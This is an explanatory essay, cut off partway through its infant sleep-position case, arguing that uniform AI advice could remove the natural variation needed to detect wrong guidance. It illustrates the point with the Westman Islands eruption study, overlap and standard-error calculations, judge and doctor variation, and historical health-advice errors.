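# Lost natural variation when everyone receives the same AI guidance

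## How comparing different choices shows which ones work

People learned much of what they know about how to live by comparing lives. People leave their home town or stay, marry at 22 or at 40, and put their savings into a house or never buy one. Such differences, which nobody arranged for the sake of learning, are natural variation. When enough people have made each choice, a careful observer can compare how they fared and learn which choice tends to turn out better.

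Advice from AI systems could make it harder to learn by comparing people who made different choices. A chatbot can answer the same question for millions of people. If it, or several chatbots that agree, recommends the same option to nearly everyone in the same situation, and most people follow the recommendation, few people will have chosen anything else. If the recommendation is wrong, the lack of comparisons will make the mistake harder to detect. The worry is greatest for long-run wellbeing, such as health in old age, lifetime earnings, or the state of a marriage after thirty years.

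### Moving away at 25

A 25-year-old woman in a fishing town is offered a job in the capital. If she goes, she will find out what she earns there, whom she meets and whether she likes it, but not how her life at home would have gone. What would have happened to the same person under the other choice is called the counterfactual, and nobody ever observes it. If her first year in the city is miserable, she cannot tell whether the year at home would have been worse.

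So she has to learn from other people. Suppose everyone around her advises her to move. To judge that advice, she can compare people who followed it with people of similar age, schooling and family who stayed at home. Those who stayed show roughly how the movers would have fared if they had stayed too. This works only on average, and only if the two groups were alike before anyone moved, which they often were not. People who have just lost a job are more likely to leave town, and they may go on earning less than their old neighbours wherever they live. An observer could then blame the move for lower earnings that the movers would have had anyway. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a difference in outcomes comes from who chose an option and not from the option itself.

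Accidents occasionally avoid this problem by creating a natural experiment, an event or rule outside people's control that changes what some of them choose and not others. An unusually clean one began on 23 January 1973, when a volcano erupted on Iceland's Westman Islands, a few hundred metres from a fishing town of 5,200 people. Everyone left within hours. Over the next five months, lava and ash destroyed roughly 30 per cent of the homes, and a government fund paid the owners the replacement value in cash. Most islanders eventually came back, but 42 per cent of those who had lost their homes were still away at the end of 1975, compared with 27 per cent of those whose homes survived.

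Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson (2016), in *The Gift of Moving*, used the eruption to estimate how moving affects earnings. They first checked that the two groups had been mostly alike before the eruption. House values, ages and family sizes hardly differed, though the destroyed houses were about two years older. They then followed the islanders through tax records from 1981 to 2014.

Among islanders who were under 25 at the time, those from destroyed houses later earned about $3,000 a year more than those from surviving houses, counting movers and stayers alike. Losing a house raised the share who moved by only about 11.4 percentage points. If those extra moves account for the whole difference in earnings, each must have added about $3,000 divided by 0.114, or some $26,600 a year. Adjusting for age, sex and ties to the islands brings the figure to $27,500, which is 83 per cent of the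 average earnings of the group from surviving houses. The table compares these adjusted estimates with those from directly comparing movers with stayers.

| Age at the eruption | Movers compared directly with stayers | Effect of moving, estimated from the eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | about $1,900 a year less | about $27,500 a year more |
| 25 and older | about $3,000 a year less | about $3,900 a year less (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

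So for the young, even the sign of the direct comparison is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the kind of confounding just described: the islands were prosperous, so people who chose to leave often did so after a setback.

The estimate has a wide margin of error, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly $2,000 to $53,000 a year. The published version, *The Gift of Moving* (2022), warns of substantial statistical uncertainty. The estimate also describes only the people who moved because they had lost their homes and would otherwise have stayed. They may well be the islanders least suited to a town that lived off fish, and someone well suited to fishing might have lost by leaving. The estimate offers little comfort to the woman of 25 either, because she falls just on the side of the age cutoff where the economists found no gain. They chose 25 as the age by which most people have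 settled on a career.

The timing of the comparison matters as much as the size of the gain. Young people from destroyed houses earned less than those whose houses survived until their mid-twenties, probably because they stayed in education longer. Someone comparing the groups after five years would therefore have advised the young to go home. Those from destroyed houses later pulled ahead, and the estimated gain from moving grew to around $50,000 a year by age 50.

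Any such finding depends on people having made different choices and kept to them for decades. Suppose that in 1973 every family on the islands had consulted the same trusted adviser, who told them all to return, and nearly all did. The lava would have destroyed the same houses, but losing a house would have changed hardly anyone's decision to move, and researchers could not have learned from the tax records what moving was worth.

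### The argument in premises

That imaginary adviser contains the whole argument in miniature. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Societies learn which life strategies work partly by comparing people who chose differently. (Empirical.)
2. Uniform guidance concentrates choices, so that a larger share of the population makes the most common one. (Empirical.)
3. Concentrated choices leave few comparisons. (Statistical.)
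4. Therefore errors in the guidance last longer, above all where the harm takes decades to appear. (A conclusion, which is statistical as far as comparisons go and empirical as to whether anything else would expose the error.)

The opening premise includes the word "partly" because researchers can also run randomised trials. They have done so even for moving. Nakamura and colleagues cite a trial in which workers were randomly given an $8.50 bus ticket to encourage them to go. But no one can randomly assign people to marry, emigrate for good or have a third child, and trials that last forty years are rare in any field. For choices like these, comparing people who happened to differ often provides the best evidence there is. Ordinary people also make such comparisons, as when they look at how an older cousin's decision turned out, but they don't always do it well. Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral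 Causal Inference*, models decision-makers who learn what their actions cause from data that their own choices have shaped, and who adjust for the wrong things. He finds limits to how much worse off this can make them, and under some conditions the harm is much smaller. This is somewhat reassuring about learning from data of one's own making, although his model concerns faulty adjustment and not a shortage of people to compare.

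How much guidance concentrates choices depends on how uniform the advice is and how many people follow it. For a Salon article (2025), the writers asked ChatGPT 100 times to recommend an ice cream flavour from the chain Baskin-Robbins, posing as a new customer each time. In 96 answers it named one of the same two flavours. The test involved a minor choice and measured only the recommendations, not whether people would follow them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) examines people who delegate the choice itself to an AI agent, so they no longer decide separately whether to follow its advice. Delegation made their choices less distinctive and less diverse than the ones they made for themselves.

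Tailoring advice to each person may not solve the problem. According to Columbia Business School's account of the same research, agents that knew a user's past preferences softened the effect only slightly, and they narrowed the range of things each user tried. A deeper problem is that learning which choices work requires similar people to choose differently, a condition statisticians call overlap. Perfectly tailored advice that everyone follows removes overlap, just as giving everyone the same answer does. If an adviser tells every outgoing 25-year-old to move and every shy one to stay, people still do different things, but there are no outgoing people who stayed to compare with those who left.

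The premise about comparisons doesn't depend on evidence about AI. If 6,000 of 10,000 similar people move and 4,000 stay, both groups are large enough to compare. If 9,900 move, only 100 stayers are left for comparison, and they are unlikely to be typical, because people who reject advice that almost everybody trusts tend to have particular reasons for doing so. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes the extreme case, in which a whole population shares an exposure. The standard methods of comparing sick and healthy people then cannot identify that exposure as a cause. They still find differences between the two groups, but these are differences in susceptibility, and researchers may mistake them for an explanation of the disease. Rose judged that studying one suspected cause within Scotland would have been futile, because everyone there was exposed to it.

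His example also shows how such an error can come to light, since a researcher who finds no unexposed people in Scotland can look for them elsewhere. If people in every country consult the same adviser, unexposed people become much harder to find anywhere. Researchers can still make comparisons with earlier generations, who lived before the advice, but those generations also had different food, jobs and medicine.

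Slow harms are harder to detect without a comparison group than fast ones. If a recommended recipe makes people ill the same evening, they don't need a comparison group, because they remember feeling well at lunch. Someone whose health fails at 60 after following advice since 25 has no similar memory to compare with, because she has never been 60 before. Only other 60-year-olds who lived differently could show her that her condition was not just a normal part of being that age. New 25-year-olds start following the same advice every year, so by the time anyone can suspect an error, people have been acting on it for decades. It is unclear from this argument how many years uniform guidance would add to the delay, and it may add none if a laboratory finding or a trial would have exposed the mistake anyway.

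### Where the argument comes from

The best-known precursor of this argument is in the third chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill holds that, as long as human beings are fallible, there should be different "experiments of living", and that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". He grants that custom is evidence of what people's experience has taught them. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not fit the person making the choice. He therefore wants people to have the freest possible scope to try uncustomary things, so that in time it may become clear which of them deserve to become customs. He thinks only a few people will ever find an improvement, but everyone else can benefit by copying them.

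Mill also describes how the learning happens. It is generally the unlikeness of another person, he writes, that first draws someone's attention to the faults of their own way of living. And he saw that a uniform society need not be a static one. The conformity that he feared for Europe allows change, "provided all change together". The remark fits an AI adviser remarkably well. When its developer releases a new version, the recommendation may switch for everybody at once, and an observer can then compare only the years before with the years after, along with everything else that changed in between. (Mill's own cautionary example, a China stationary for thousands of years, is a Victorian caricature, and the argument is better off without it.)

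Some readers think Mill's experiments in living need not compare populations. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser 2024) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's reading, in which the model case is Mill's own life. He lived by one conception of the good and found it inadequate. Such a first-person experiment can succeed without a comparison group, because a person can feel that a way of life no longer fulfills them. But they can't learn from it what they would have earned elsewhere, or whether they would have lived longer. *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (Muldoon 2015) presents a more social version, in which people's ability to reject consensus views and try alternatives justifies a political culture.

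Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger applied this worry to machines in their book *Guardrails* (2024). Their essay adapted from the book, *Can We Trust AI to Make Decisions?* in Skeptic, uses as its main example the self-driving car company Waymo, which for years recorded how drivers behaved on American roads. To work out the best response to a situation, Waymo's system needed data on drivers who had responded in different ways and on what happened to each. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger then imagine people leaving more and more of their decisions to machines. A growing share of recorded decisions would be ones that machines recommended. Later machines would train on that record, and each round would reinforce the cautious choices of the one before, so the data would become less varied. They call the end state a "decisional monoculture" and expect it to do damage in two ways. If the world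 changes, the machines will have no examples of the behaviour that would now suit it. Even if the world stays the same, they will pass over every option that starts out worse than the established one, as the early steam engine was worse than the horse.

This is the closest published argument to the premises above, but it differs from them in two ways. *Skeptic* covers what machines can learn, whereas the loss falls equally on economists who study tax records and on anyone who learns from how an older cousin's choices turned out. It also treats machine learning as incapable of experiment, which is too strong. Engineers can build a system to explore, meaning that it tries options that do not currently look best in order to learn how good they are, though Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger doubt that the public would accept this. Other researchers have since begun to model the general idea formally.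 In the simulations of *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), researchers can ask an AI tool which computational methods the most successful researcher anywhere is using, and it gives them all the same answer regardless of the rest of their work. The simulations track how long the community's differences in practice survive.

### Two neighbouring claims

People often object to everyone following the same AI advice because they think sameness is bad in itself. Mill believed this too, and he defends both this view and the argument from lost comparisons in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, sometimes within a page. He writes that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, whether or not it is best in itself. On that view, uniform guidance would be a loss even if all of it were correct and everyone knew it. The argument from lost comparisons,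 by contrast, applies only if the advice might be wrong.

Another complaint is that a shared error harms many people at once. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises the research on algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on one underlying model, and outcome homogenization, where their decisions and errors become correlated as a result. This complaint is about how many people a mistake reaches, so it applies fully even to mistakes that everyone notices by the next morning. The argument from lost comparisons is instead about how long a mistake goes unnoticed.

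A small amount of variation can reveal a shared error even when it protects few people from it. Suppose an adviser withholds a recommendation from a randomly chosen 2 per cent of its users so that their outcomes can serve as a comparison. If the recommendation is harmful, the other 98 per cent still receive it. But with millions of users, 2 per cent is tens of thousands of people, which may be enough to discover that the recommendation was wrong.

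## What a comparison needs, and what uniform advice takes away

Two per cent of a large population makes a fair comparison group if its members are chosen at random. People who choose to reject advice may be too few and too unusual to serve as one. Basic statistics can show how serious each problem becomes as more people follow the same advice.

### Two potential outcomes for each person

Suppose an adviser recommends that the woman with the job offer move to the capital (option A) rather than stay in the fishing town (option B). Her wellbeing at 55 will be Y(A) if she moves and Y(B) if she stays. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The effect of moving on her is Y(A) − Y(B), which no one can calculate because only one of the two outcomes can be observed.

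Averages are more tractable. A researcher can estimate the average of Y(A) from people who moved and the average of Y(B) from people who stayed, if two conditions hold. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, set them out. Let X stand for everything the researcher knows about a person before the choice, such as age, schooling and temperament. Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same X, it is as good as random who chooses which option. Overlap, the need for similar people to choose differently, means in symbols that

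0 < P(A|X) < 1,

where P(A|X) is the probability that someone with characteristics X chooses A.

An invented example shows why a comparison needs overlap. In it, 1,000 outgoing and 1,000 shy people either move or stay, and at age 55 they rate their wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives their average ratings in two cases. In the first, they decide for themselves. In the second, an adviser tells every outgoing person to move and every shy person to stay, and they all obey.

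| | Moved, no adviser | Stayed, no adviser | Moved, with adviser | Stayed, with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 7.0 (800 people) | 7.2 (200 people) | 7.0 (1,000 people) | nobody |
| Shy | 6.0 (200 people) | 6.2 (800 people) | nobody | 6.2 (1,000 people) |

Without the adviser, outgoing people are more likely to move, and they are happier wherever they live. Movers therefore average 6.8 for wellbeing and stayers 6.4, even though moving lowers wellbeing by 0.2 for outgoing and shy people alike. The researcher finds this effect by comparing outgoing movers with outgoing stayers, and shy movers with shy stayers.

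With the adviser, movers average 7.0 and stayers 6.2, so moving looks even better than before. This time the researcher cannot correct the mistake, because P(A|X) is 1 for outgoing people, so none of them stayed. The records are consistent with any average Y(B) from 0 to 10 for this group, so moving could have lowered their average wellbeing by as much as 3 points or raised it by as much as 7. Collecting the same records on more people would not narrow that range.

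### Why personalised advice does not restore overlap

The adviser in the example tailors its advice only crudely, but knowing far more about each person would not help. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) write a recommendation as f(X), a function of the characteristics available to the algorithm. So two people with the same X get the same recommendation, however complicated f is.

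In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a person also has private information, U, which the algorithm lacks, so two people with the same X and the same recommendation may still choose differently. One man stays in the fishing town against advice because he knows his father is dying. His choice helps restore overlap, since someone with his characteristics has now stayed. But his father's death will also affect his wellbeing, so his outcome is a poor guide to how the others would have fared had they stayed. The model treats U as a confounder because it influences both the decision and the outcome.

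The adviser may also have information that the researcher lacks. People tell chatbots about illnesses and failing marriages that never show up in tax records. If the adviser answers two people differently because one is ill, an economist with only the tax records would see two similar people who received different advice, and might mistake this for useful variation. A researcher with all of the adviser's information would avoid that mistake, but would find no comparable people who had received different advice.

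This is an extreme form of a tension that D'Amour and colleagues describe in ordinary research. Recording more about people makes it more believable that the researcher has captured every confounder, but it also makes their choices easier to predict, and a perfectly predictable choice leaves no overlap. D'Amour and colleagues also show how demanding overlap is. If everyone, whatever their characteristics, has at least a 1 per cent chance of choosing each option, no method of guessing people's choices from those characteristics can be right more than 99 per cent of the time. This gives a test of an AI adviser's effect. If someone can guess from users' profiles what 99.9 per cent of them will do, then some kinds of people have less than a 1 per cent chance of choosing otherwise. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) warns that clinical decision support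 systems and fixed treatment rules could violate the overlap assumption, which most causal analyses take for granted.

A researcher who wants to know only whether the advice was good for those who took it needs less than full overlap. P(A|X) only has to stay below 1, so that every follower has some counterpart who chose otherwise, and there need not be followers who resemble each dissenter. This helps little here, because uniform guidance makes those counterparts scarce.

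Chance can restore overlap even when the adviser knows everything. Chatbots don't always give the same answer to the same question, and even in the Salon test a few ice cream recommendations fell outside the two favourites. If these stray answers are unrelated to who is asking, the people who receive and act on them make an excellent comparison group. Making a chatbot more consistent removes this variation too.

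### Filling the gap with assumptions

Researchers who have no outcomes for some group can still guess at them. For instance, they might assume that the effect of moving changes smoothly with age, and extend the trend from ages where people choose differently to an age where everyone makes the same choice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that learning without overlap typically requires strong assumptions of this sort.

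De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied how such guesses can go wrong at a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers had 83,311 reports but could see whether a child later went into care only where the workers had investigated. A model trained on those cases has no outcomes for the kinds of report that every worker dismisses, so its predictions for them are extrapolated. This would be true even if the records contained everything the workers knew.

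To see how much this could matter, De-Arteaga and colleagues altered the records so that workers dismissed many more reports and were right every time. A model trained only on the investigated cases then predicted poorly for the dismissed ones, and tests on the investigated cases did not reveal the problem. In the real records the problem was small, probably because there were few kinds of report that workers almost always dismissed.

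Where an outcome is missing, De-Arteaga and colleagues assume that experts who consistently agree about that kind of case are right, and use their verdict instead. This may be sensible for experienced call workers, but it can't test uniform guidance, because it assumes that the advice is right. They leave agreement that comes from shared misconceptions to future work. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), which deals with defendants whom judges kept in jail, observes that all methods of filling in missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

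### Too few dissenters

Advice rarely persuades quite everyone, so suppose that a few people of every kind dissent, and that they resemble the followers in every respect except their choice. The remaining difficulty is their number. Researchers measure the uncertainty in a difference between two averages by its standard error, which in this case is

s√(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who chose A and B, and s is the standard deviation of wellbeing, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

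In an invented example, researchers track a panel of 10,000 people, s is 2 on the wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, and the advice lowers wellbeing by 0.2. If half the panel follow the advice, the standard error is 0.04. The harm is five times that, so the researchers are very unlikely to miss it. If 99 per cent follow the advice, 9,900 followers are compared with 100 dissenters, and the standard error is 0.20, as large as the harm. The researchers have only about one chance in six of finding a statistically significant harm, and about the same chance of finding that the followers' average wellbeing is higher than the dissenters'.

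Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 dissenters. If the researchers added a million followers to the panel but no dissenters, the standard error would still be 0.20. Someone judging a claim that advice works should therefore ask how many dissenters the study included, even if it had many users.

But the same formula also shows that a small share of dissenters can suffice if the population is large. With a million people and 99 per cent following the advice, there are 10,000 dissenters, the standard error is 0.02, and a harm of 0.2 is obvious. A smaller panel can also work. Oster (2019), in *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors*, uses data from the Nurses' Health Study, which recruited about 120,000 nurses in 1976 and has surveyed them every two years since. A panel of that size with 99 per cent adherence would have 1,200 dissenters and a standard error of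 about 0.06, which is small enough to detect the same harm. At 99.9 per cent adherence, it would have 120 dissenters and a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large to detect it reliably.

A large sample helps less if the advice suits some people and harms others. If the million people fall into 1,000 equally common kinds, each kind has 990 followers and 10 dissenters. The standard error for any one kind is then about 0.64, so the researchers could barely estimate the effect on each kind of person, even though they would know the average effect on everyone very well. If half the kinds gained 0.2 and the other half lost 0.2, the average would be zero and the advice would look harmless. D'Amour and colleagues give a more general formula for the best precision that a broad class of methods can reach. The formula divides by the probability of each choice at every value of X, so one kind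 of person who almost never dissents can add a lot of uncertainty to the overall result.

### Unusual dissenters

The calculation so far assumed that the dissenters were just like the followers. Suppose instead that people's inclination to reject advice follows a normal distribution, and that those most inclined to reject it do so. Suppose also that, before the advice has any effect, wellbeing is on average 0.1 lower for each standard deviation of this inclination, perhaps because people who are more inclined to dissent have had more trouble in their lives and trust fewer people. The advice still lowers the wellbeing of anyone who follows it by 0.2.

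If half the population follow the advice, the average dissenter is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in inclination and the average follower about 0.8 below it. This gap of 1.6 standard deviations makes followers 0.16 better off before any effect of the advice. In a direct comparison, the effect of the advice would therefore appear to be −0.04 instead of −0.2. If 99 per cent follow it, the dissenters are the 1 per cent with the strongest inclination, and the gap grows to about 2.7 standard deviations. Followers are then 0.27 better off before any effect of the advice, so the harmful advice appears to raise wellbeing by 0.07.

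| Share following the advice | Dissenters per 10,000 people | Standard error with 10,000 people | Standard error with 1 million people | Apparent effect of the advice (true effect −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.20 | 0.02 | +0.07 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 | +0.14 |

More data does not solve this problem, and in one respect makes it worse. With 10,000 people and 99 per cent adherence, an apparent gain of 0.07 could easily be due to chance, so a careful researcher would suspend judgement. With a million people, the same apparent gain is more than three standard errors from zero, and the researcher could confidently conclude that the advice works.

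The example is somewhat contrived. Most of the distortion (0.16 of the eventual 0.27) is already there at an even split, so concentration only worsens confounding that already exists. If the link between dissent and wellbeing were a fifth as strong, the harm would still show at 99 per cent adherence, as an apparent effect of about −0.15. Dissenters could also be better off to begin with, if rejecting advice took money or education. Reversing the link while keeping its strength would make the harm look like −0.47, and could make good advice look dangerous. More generally, dissenters become less typical as they become fewer, whenever the same trait drives both dissent and wellbeing.

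A researcher could try to measure people's inclination to dissent and compare only those who share it. In this example, that comparison would be impossible for lack of overlap. Everyone above a certain level of inclination rejects the advice and everyone below it complies, so no follower has the same inclination as any dissenter. Inclination doesn't determine real choices this strictly, and a researcher can remove part of the confounding by adjusting for schooling, income and health.

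Oster's study of vitamin E supplements suggests that such adjustments can fall well short. Studies published in 1993 linked vitamin E to less heart disease, and more people began to take it. In 2004 a review of randomised trials found that it did not help and might even increase mortality, and consumption fell. People who look after their health had taken up the pills when the advice favoured them. Before 1993, users were 0.7 percentage points less likely to smoke than non-users. The gap was 4 points between 1993 and 2004, and 1.6 points afterwards.

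The apparent benefits rose and fell in step. Among the nurses, those taking vitamin E before 1993 were about 10 per cent less likely to die over the next two years than those not taking it. After the favourable studies the figure rose to 25 per cent, and after 2004 it was around 10 per cent again. Oster adjusted for smoking, existing diseases and other differences, and the pattern hardly changed. She assumes that the pills had the same effect on everyone throughout. If they helped some people more than others, a change in who took them could explain part of the movement, though she thinks this less likely.

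In the invented example, the trait behind dissent had a fixed link with wellbeing, and as concentration increased, the remaining dissenters were more extreme. With vitamin E, by contrast, the recommendation strengthened the link between taking the pills and being healthy, even though many people never took them. An AI adviser could cause both kinds of confounding. Oster also points out that a false finding can sustain itself in this way. A chance result leads to advice, healthy people follow the advice, and later studies find that those who follow it are healthier. She expects such errors to last until there are better data, such as from a randomised trial.

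### Doctors and judges who disagree

People who make different choices also differ in many other ways, so researchers often prefer to study cases where someone else made the choice. Two patients with the same illness may get different drugs because their doctors have different habits. If patients don't choose their doctors for those habits, the habits work much like the lava on the Westman Islands. They affect which treatment some patients get and have no other connection with how those patients fare. Statisticians call such a factor an instrumental variable.

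Brookhart and Schneeweiss, in *Preference-Based Instrumental Variable Methods for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, list what such studies assume. Doctors must differ in how often they use the treatment. Patients must end up with a doctor for reasons unrelated to how often that doctor uses it. A doctor's preference for the treatment must also be unrelated to anything else the doctor does that could affect the patient. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* gives the example of a doctor who prefers nicotine replacement to the drug varenicline for people trying to quit smoking. Since researchers usually can't observe a preference directly, they often infer it from what the doctor prescribed to earlier patients. The method is widely used, and *Evaluating the Strength of Instrumental Variables* cites recent studies of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis and type 2 diabetes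 that rely on it.

The calculation is the same as for the islanders who lost their homes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 patients see doctors who prescribe drug A to 70 per cent of their patients, and another 5,000 see doctors who prescribe it to 30 per cent. If the drug lowers wellbeing by 0.2, the first group will be 0.08 worse off on average than the second. Dividing 0.08 by the difference in prescribing rates, 0.4, gives the drug's effect of 0.2. The difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.04, which becomes 0.1 after the same division, so the harm is just about detectable.

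If all the doctors then consult the same AI tool, one group might prescribe the drug to 51 per cent of patients and the other to 49 per cent. The researcher now has to divide by 0.02 instead. The standard error becomes 2, which is ten times the harm, and the study would need 400 times as many patients to regain its former precision. If one group of patients had been healthier by 0.01 from the start, the resulting error in the estimated effect would grow from 0.025 to 0.5. If all the doctors follow the tool exactly, the difference in prescribing is zero and the researcher cannot estimate the effect. If a few doctors still ignore the tool, they may well be unusual in other ways, which undermines the assumption that their prescribing is unrelated to the rest of their care.

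The problem is even starker in court, because a judge who jails a defendant prevents anyone from learning what that defendant would have done if free. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) examined bail decisions for 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to see whether an algorithm could predict which defendants would fail to appear in court better than judges could. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues call this arrangement essential because it shows how those defendants behave when they are free.

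The comparison showed that the strict judges were choosing poorly whom to jail. Their jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth of judges, and they reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. If they had jailed people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with a rate only 6.3 percentage points higher. Differences among the judges therefore made it possible to detect an error that many of them shared. But those differences could not show how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released. To simulate releasing them, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar defendants who had gone free.

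If every judge had followed the algorithm, defendants with the same record would have received the same decision in every courtroom. Those decisions might well have been better than the judges' own, but nobody could have checked whether the people kept in jail were as dangerous as the algorithm predicted, because none of them would have been released.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models an algorithm that learns from the past choices of recruiters who are biased against some good candidates. If the recruiters are also erratic, they occasionally interview such a candidate on a whim, and the algorithm can learn from the result. If they are too consistent, the algorithm inherits their bias. Cowgill tested the idea at a company hiring software engineers. Candidates whom the algorithm picked and human screeners did not were 14 per cent more likely to pass the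 interview and get an offer than those whom both picked. The algorithm's advantage was largest for unusual candidates whom screeners had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently.

When the screeners could see the algorithm's assessment, they deferred to it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to hire well, but it removes the inconsistency from which the next algorithm would have learned. Cowgill notes that the accidental experiments created by such inconsistency are less efficient than deliberate ones. However, nobody needs to plan them or get permission for them.

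Other evidence suggests that professionals don't always follow the advice they get. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. That leaves plenty of variation, at least with this tool and a judge who must make the final decision. The trial doesn't show whether people asking a chatbot about their own lives would reject its advice as often.

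The variation also does harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, though the other 10 per cent did better. In medicine, Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) describe more than five decades in which patients with the same condition received markedly different care depending on which clinician they saw. AI seemed likely to fix this, since an algorithm would give the same answer every time. That consistency benefits patients who would otherwise have had the worse treatment, but researchers use the same differences in care to find out which treatment is worse.

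### Comparing before with after

Even if everyone follows the advice, researchers can compare the population with itself at an earlier date. *Instrumental variable analysis in the context of dichotomous outcome and exposure* describes how drug researchers use calendar time, often relying on an event that could change how doctors or patients regard a treatment. This comparison has an advantage over those above because it needs no dissenters. It includes everyone before and after the change, so it doesn't matter what kind of person would have refused. Uniform guidance can even make the comparison sharper. If an adviser changed its recommended bedtime for millions of people overnight, and complaints of tiredness jumped within the week, hardly anyone would doubt that the new bedtime was the cause.

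Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable when outcomes are slow, because so much else changes while the researcher waits. Suppose that people's wellbeing at 55 rises by 0.01 a year for unrelated reasons, such as better medicine. That rise is negligible over one week, but it matters over decades. If 25-year-olds receive the advice in 2027, a researcher in 2057 might compare them, now 55, with people who were 55 in 2027. The unrelated improvements would have added 0.3 over those thirty years. If the advice lowered wellbeing by 0.2, it would appear to have raised it by 0.1.

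A better design compares people who turned 25 just before the advice arrived with those who turned 25 just after, both at age 55. They are only a year apart, so the background improvement is 0.01 and nearly all the harm is visible. But this works only if people take up the advice almost at once and cannot change their minds afterwards. Someone who was 26 when the adviser appeared can also ask it whether to move, and may leave a year late. If adherence rises steadily from zero to nearly 100% over ten years, people a year apart differ by only about ten percentage points in how many followed the advice. The harm then appears as a difference of about 0.02, and the background improvement offsets half of it.

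Researchers could estimate the background improvement if the advice had reached some places years before others. If it reached everyone at the same time, they have to guess how wellbeing would have changed without it. A larger population doesn't make that guess more reliable, because they have all lived through the same thirty years.

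## How wrong health advice was found out in three cases

Doctors in Europe, America and Australia gave parents two pieces of advice that turned out to harm children. Parents in Hong Kong and Israel had other habits, which provided an outside comparison. In the third case, about hormones after the menopause, many women had chosen each option, but comparing them misled researchers for about a decade.

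### Infants sleeping on their fronts

In the 1940s, books on infant care mostly told parents to lay a baby on its back or side. For *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues read 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002 to see how this advice changed. One favoured the front in 1943, and a substantial share did from 1954 to 1988, though many of these also accepted other positions. Benjamin Spock, the American author of *Baby and Child Care*, recommended the back in his 1955 edition and the front in 1956. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten its head by always turning it the same way. Babies who sleep on their fronts tend to have rounder heads, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that sleeping on the back makes babies inhale vomit.

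One doctor had already suspected that sleeping face down was dangerous. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two-thirds of infants thought to have suffocated had been lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. His report led to a campaign against front sleeping. A year later a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed did not fall unless he used a rubber sheet. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty, and the campaign did not last.

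Parents gradually began putting infants to sleep on their fronts. The table compares healthy infants with infants who died of sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, a sudden death that doctors cannot explain. It uses studies that Gilbert and colleagues collected.

| Place and years | Healthy infants on their fronts | Infants who died of cot death on their fronts |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1958–61 | 11% | 25% |
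| Northern Ireland, 1965–67 | 4% | 7% |
| Several parts of Britain, 1976–79 | 25% | 42% |
| Six areas of the United States, 1978–79 | 72% | 81% |
| Avon, England, 1987–89 | 58% | 93% |
| Southern California, 1989–92 | 68% | 67% |
| Three English regions, 1993–95 | 3% | 16% |

The studies recorded sleeping position in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, in every row except southern California, infants who died were more likely to have slept on their fronts.

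Gilbert and colleagues pooled the London and Northern Irish studies, both published by 1970, and found that the odds of cot death were 2.9 times as high for babies sleeping on their front as for those sleeping on their back (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 7.5). They argue that a review in 1970 could have exposed the danger. But if the front is compared with all other positions together, the pooled result does not become statistically significant until 1986. A careful reader in 1970 might therefore have wanted more studies before calling for new advice.

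No study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, even though several researchers were collecting the data. Froggatt, who ran the Northern Irish study, doubted his result because it held for the position infants usually slept in but not for the position in which they were found dead. Bergman reported that 85 per cent of the infants who died in a large American study were on their fronts. He dismissed this as similar to the rest of the community, but gave no figures for comparison.

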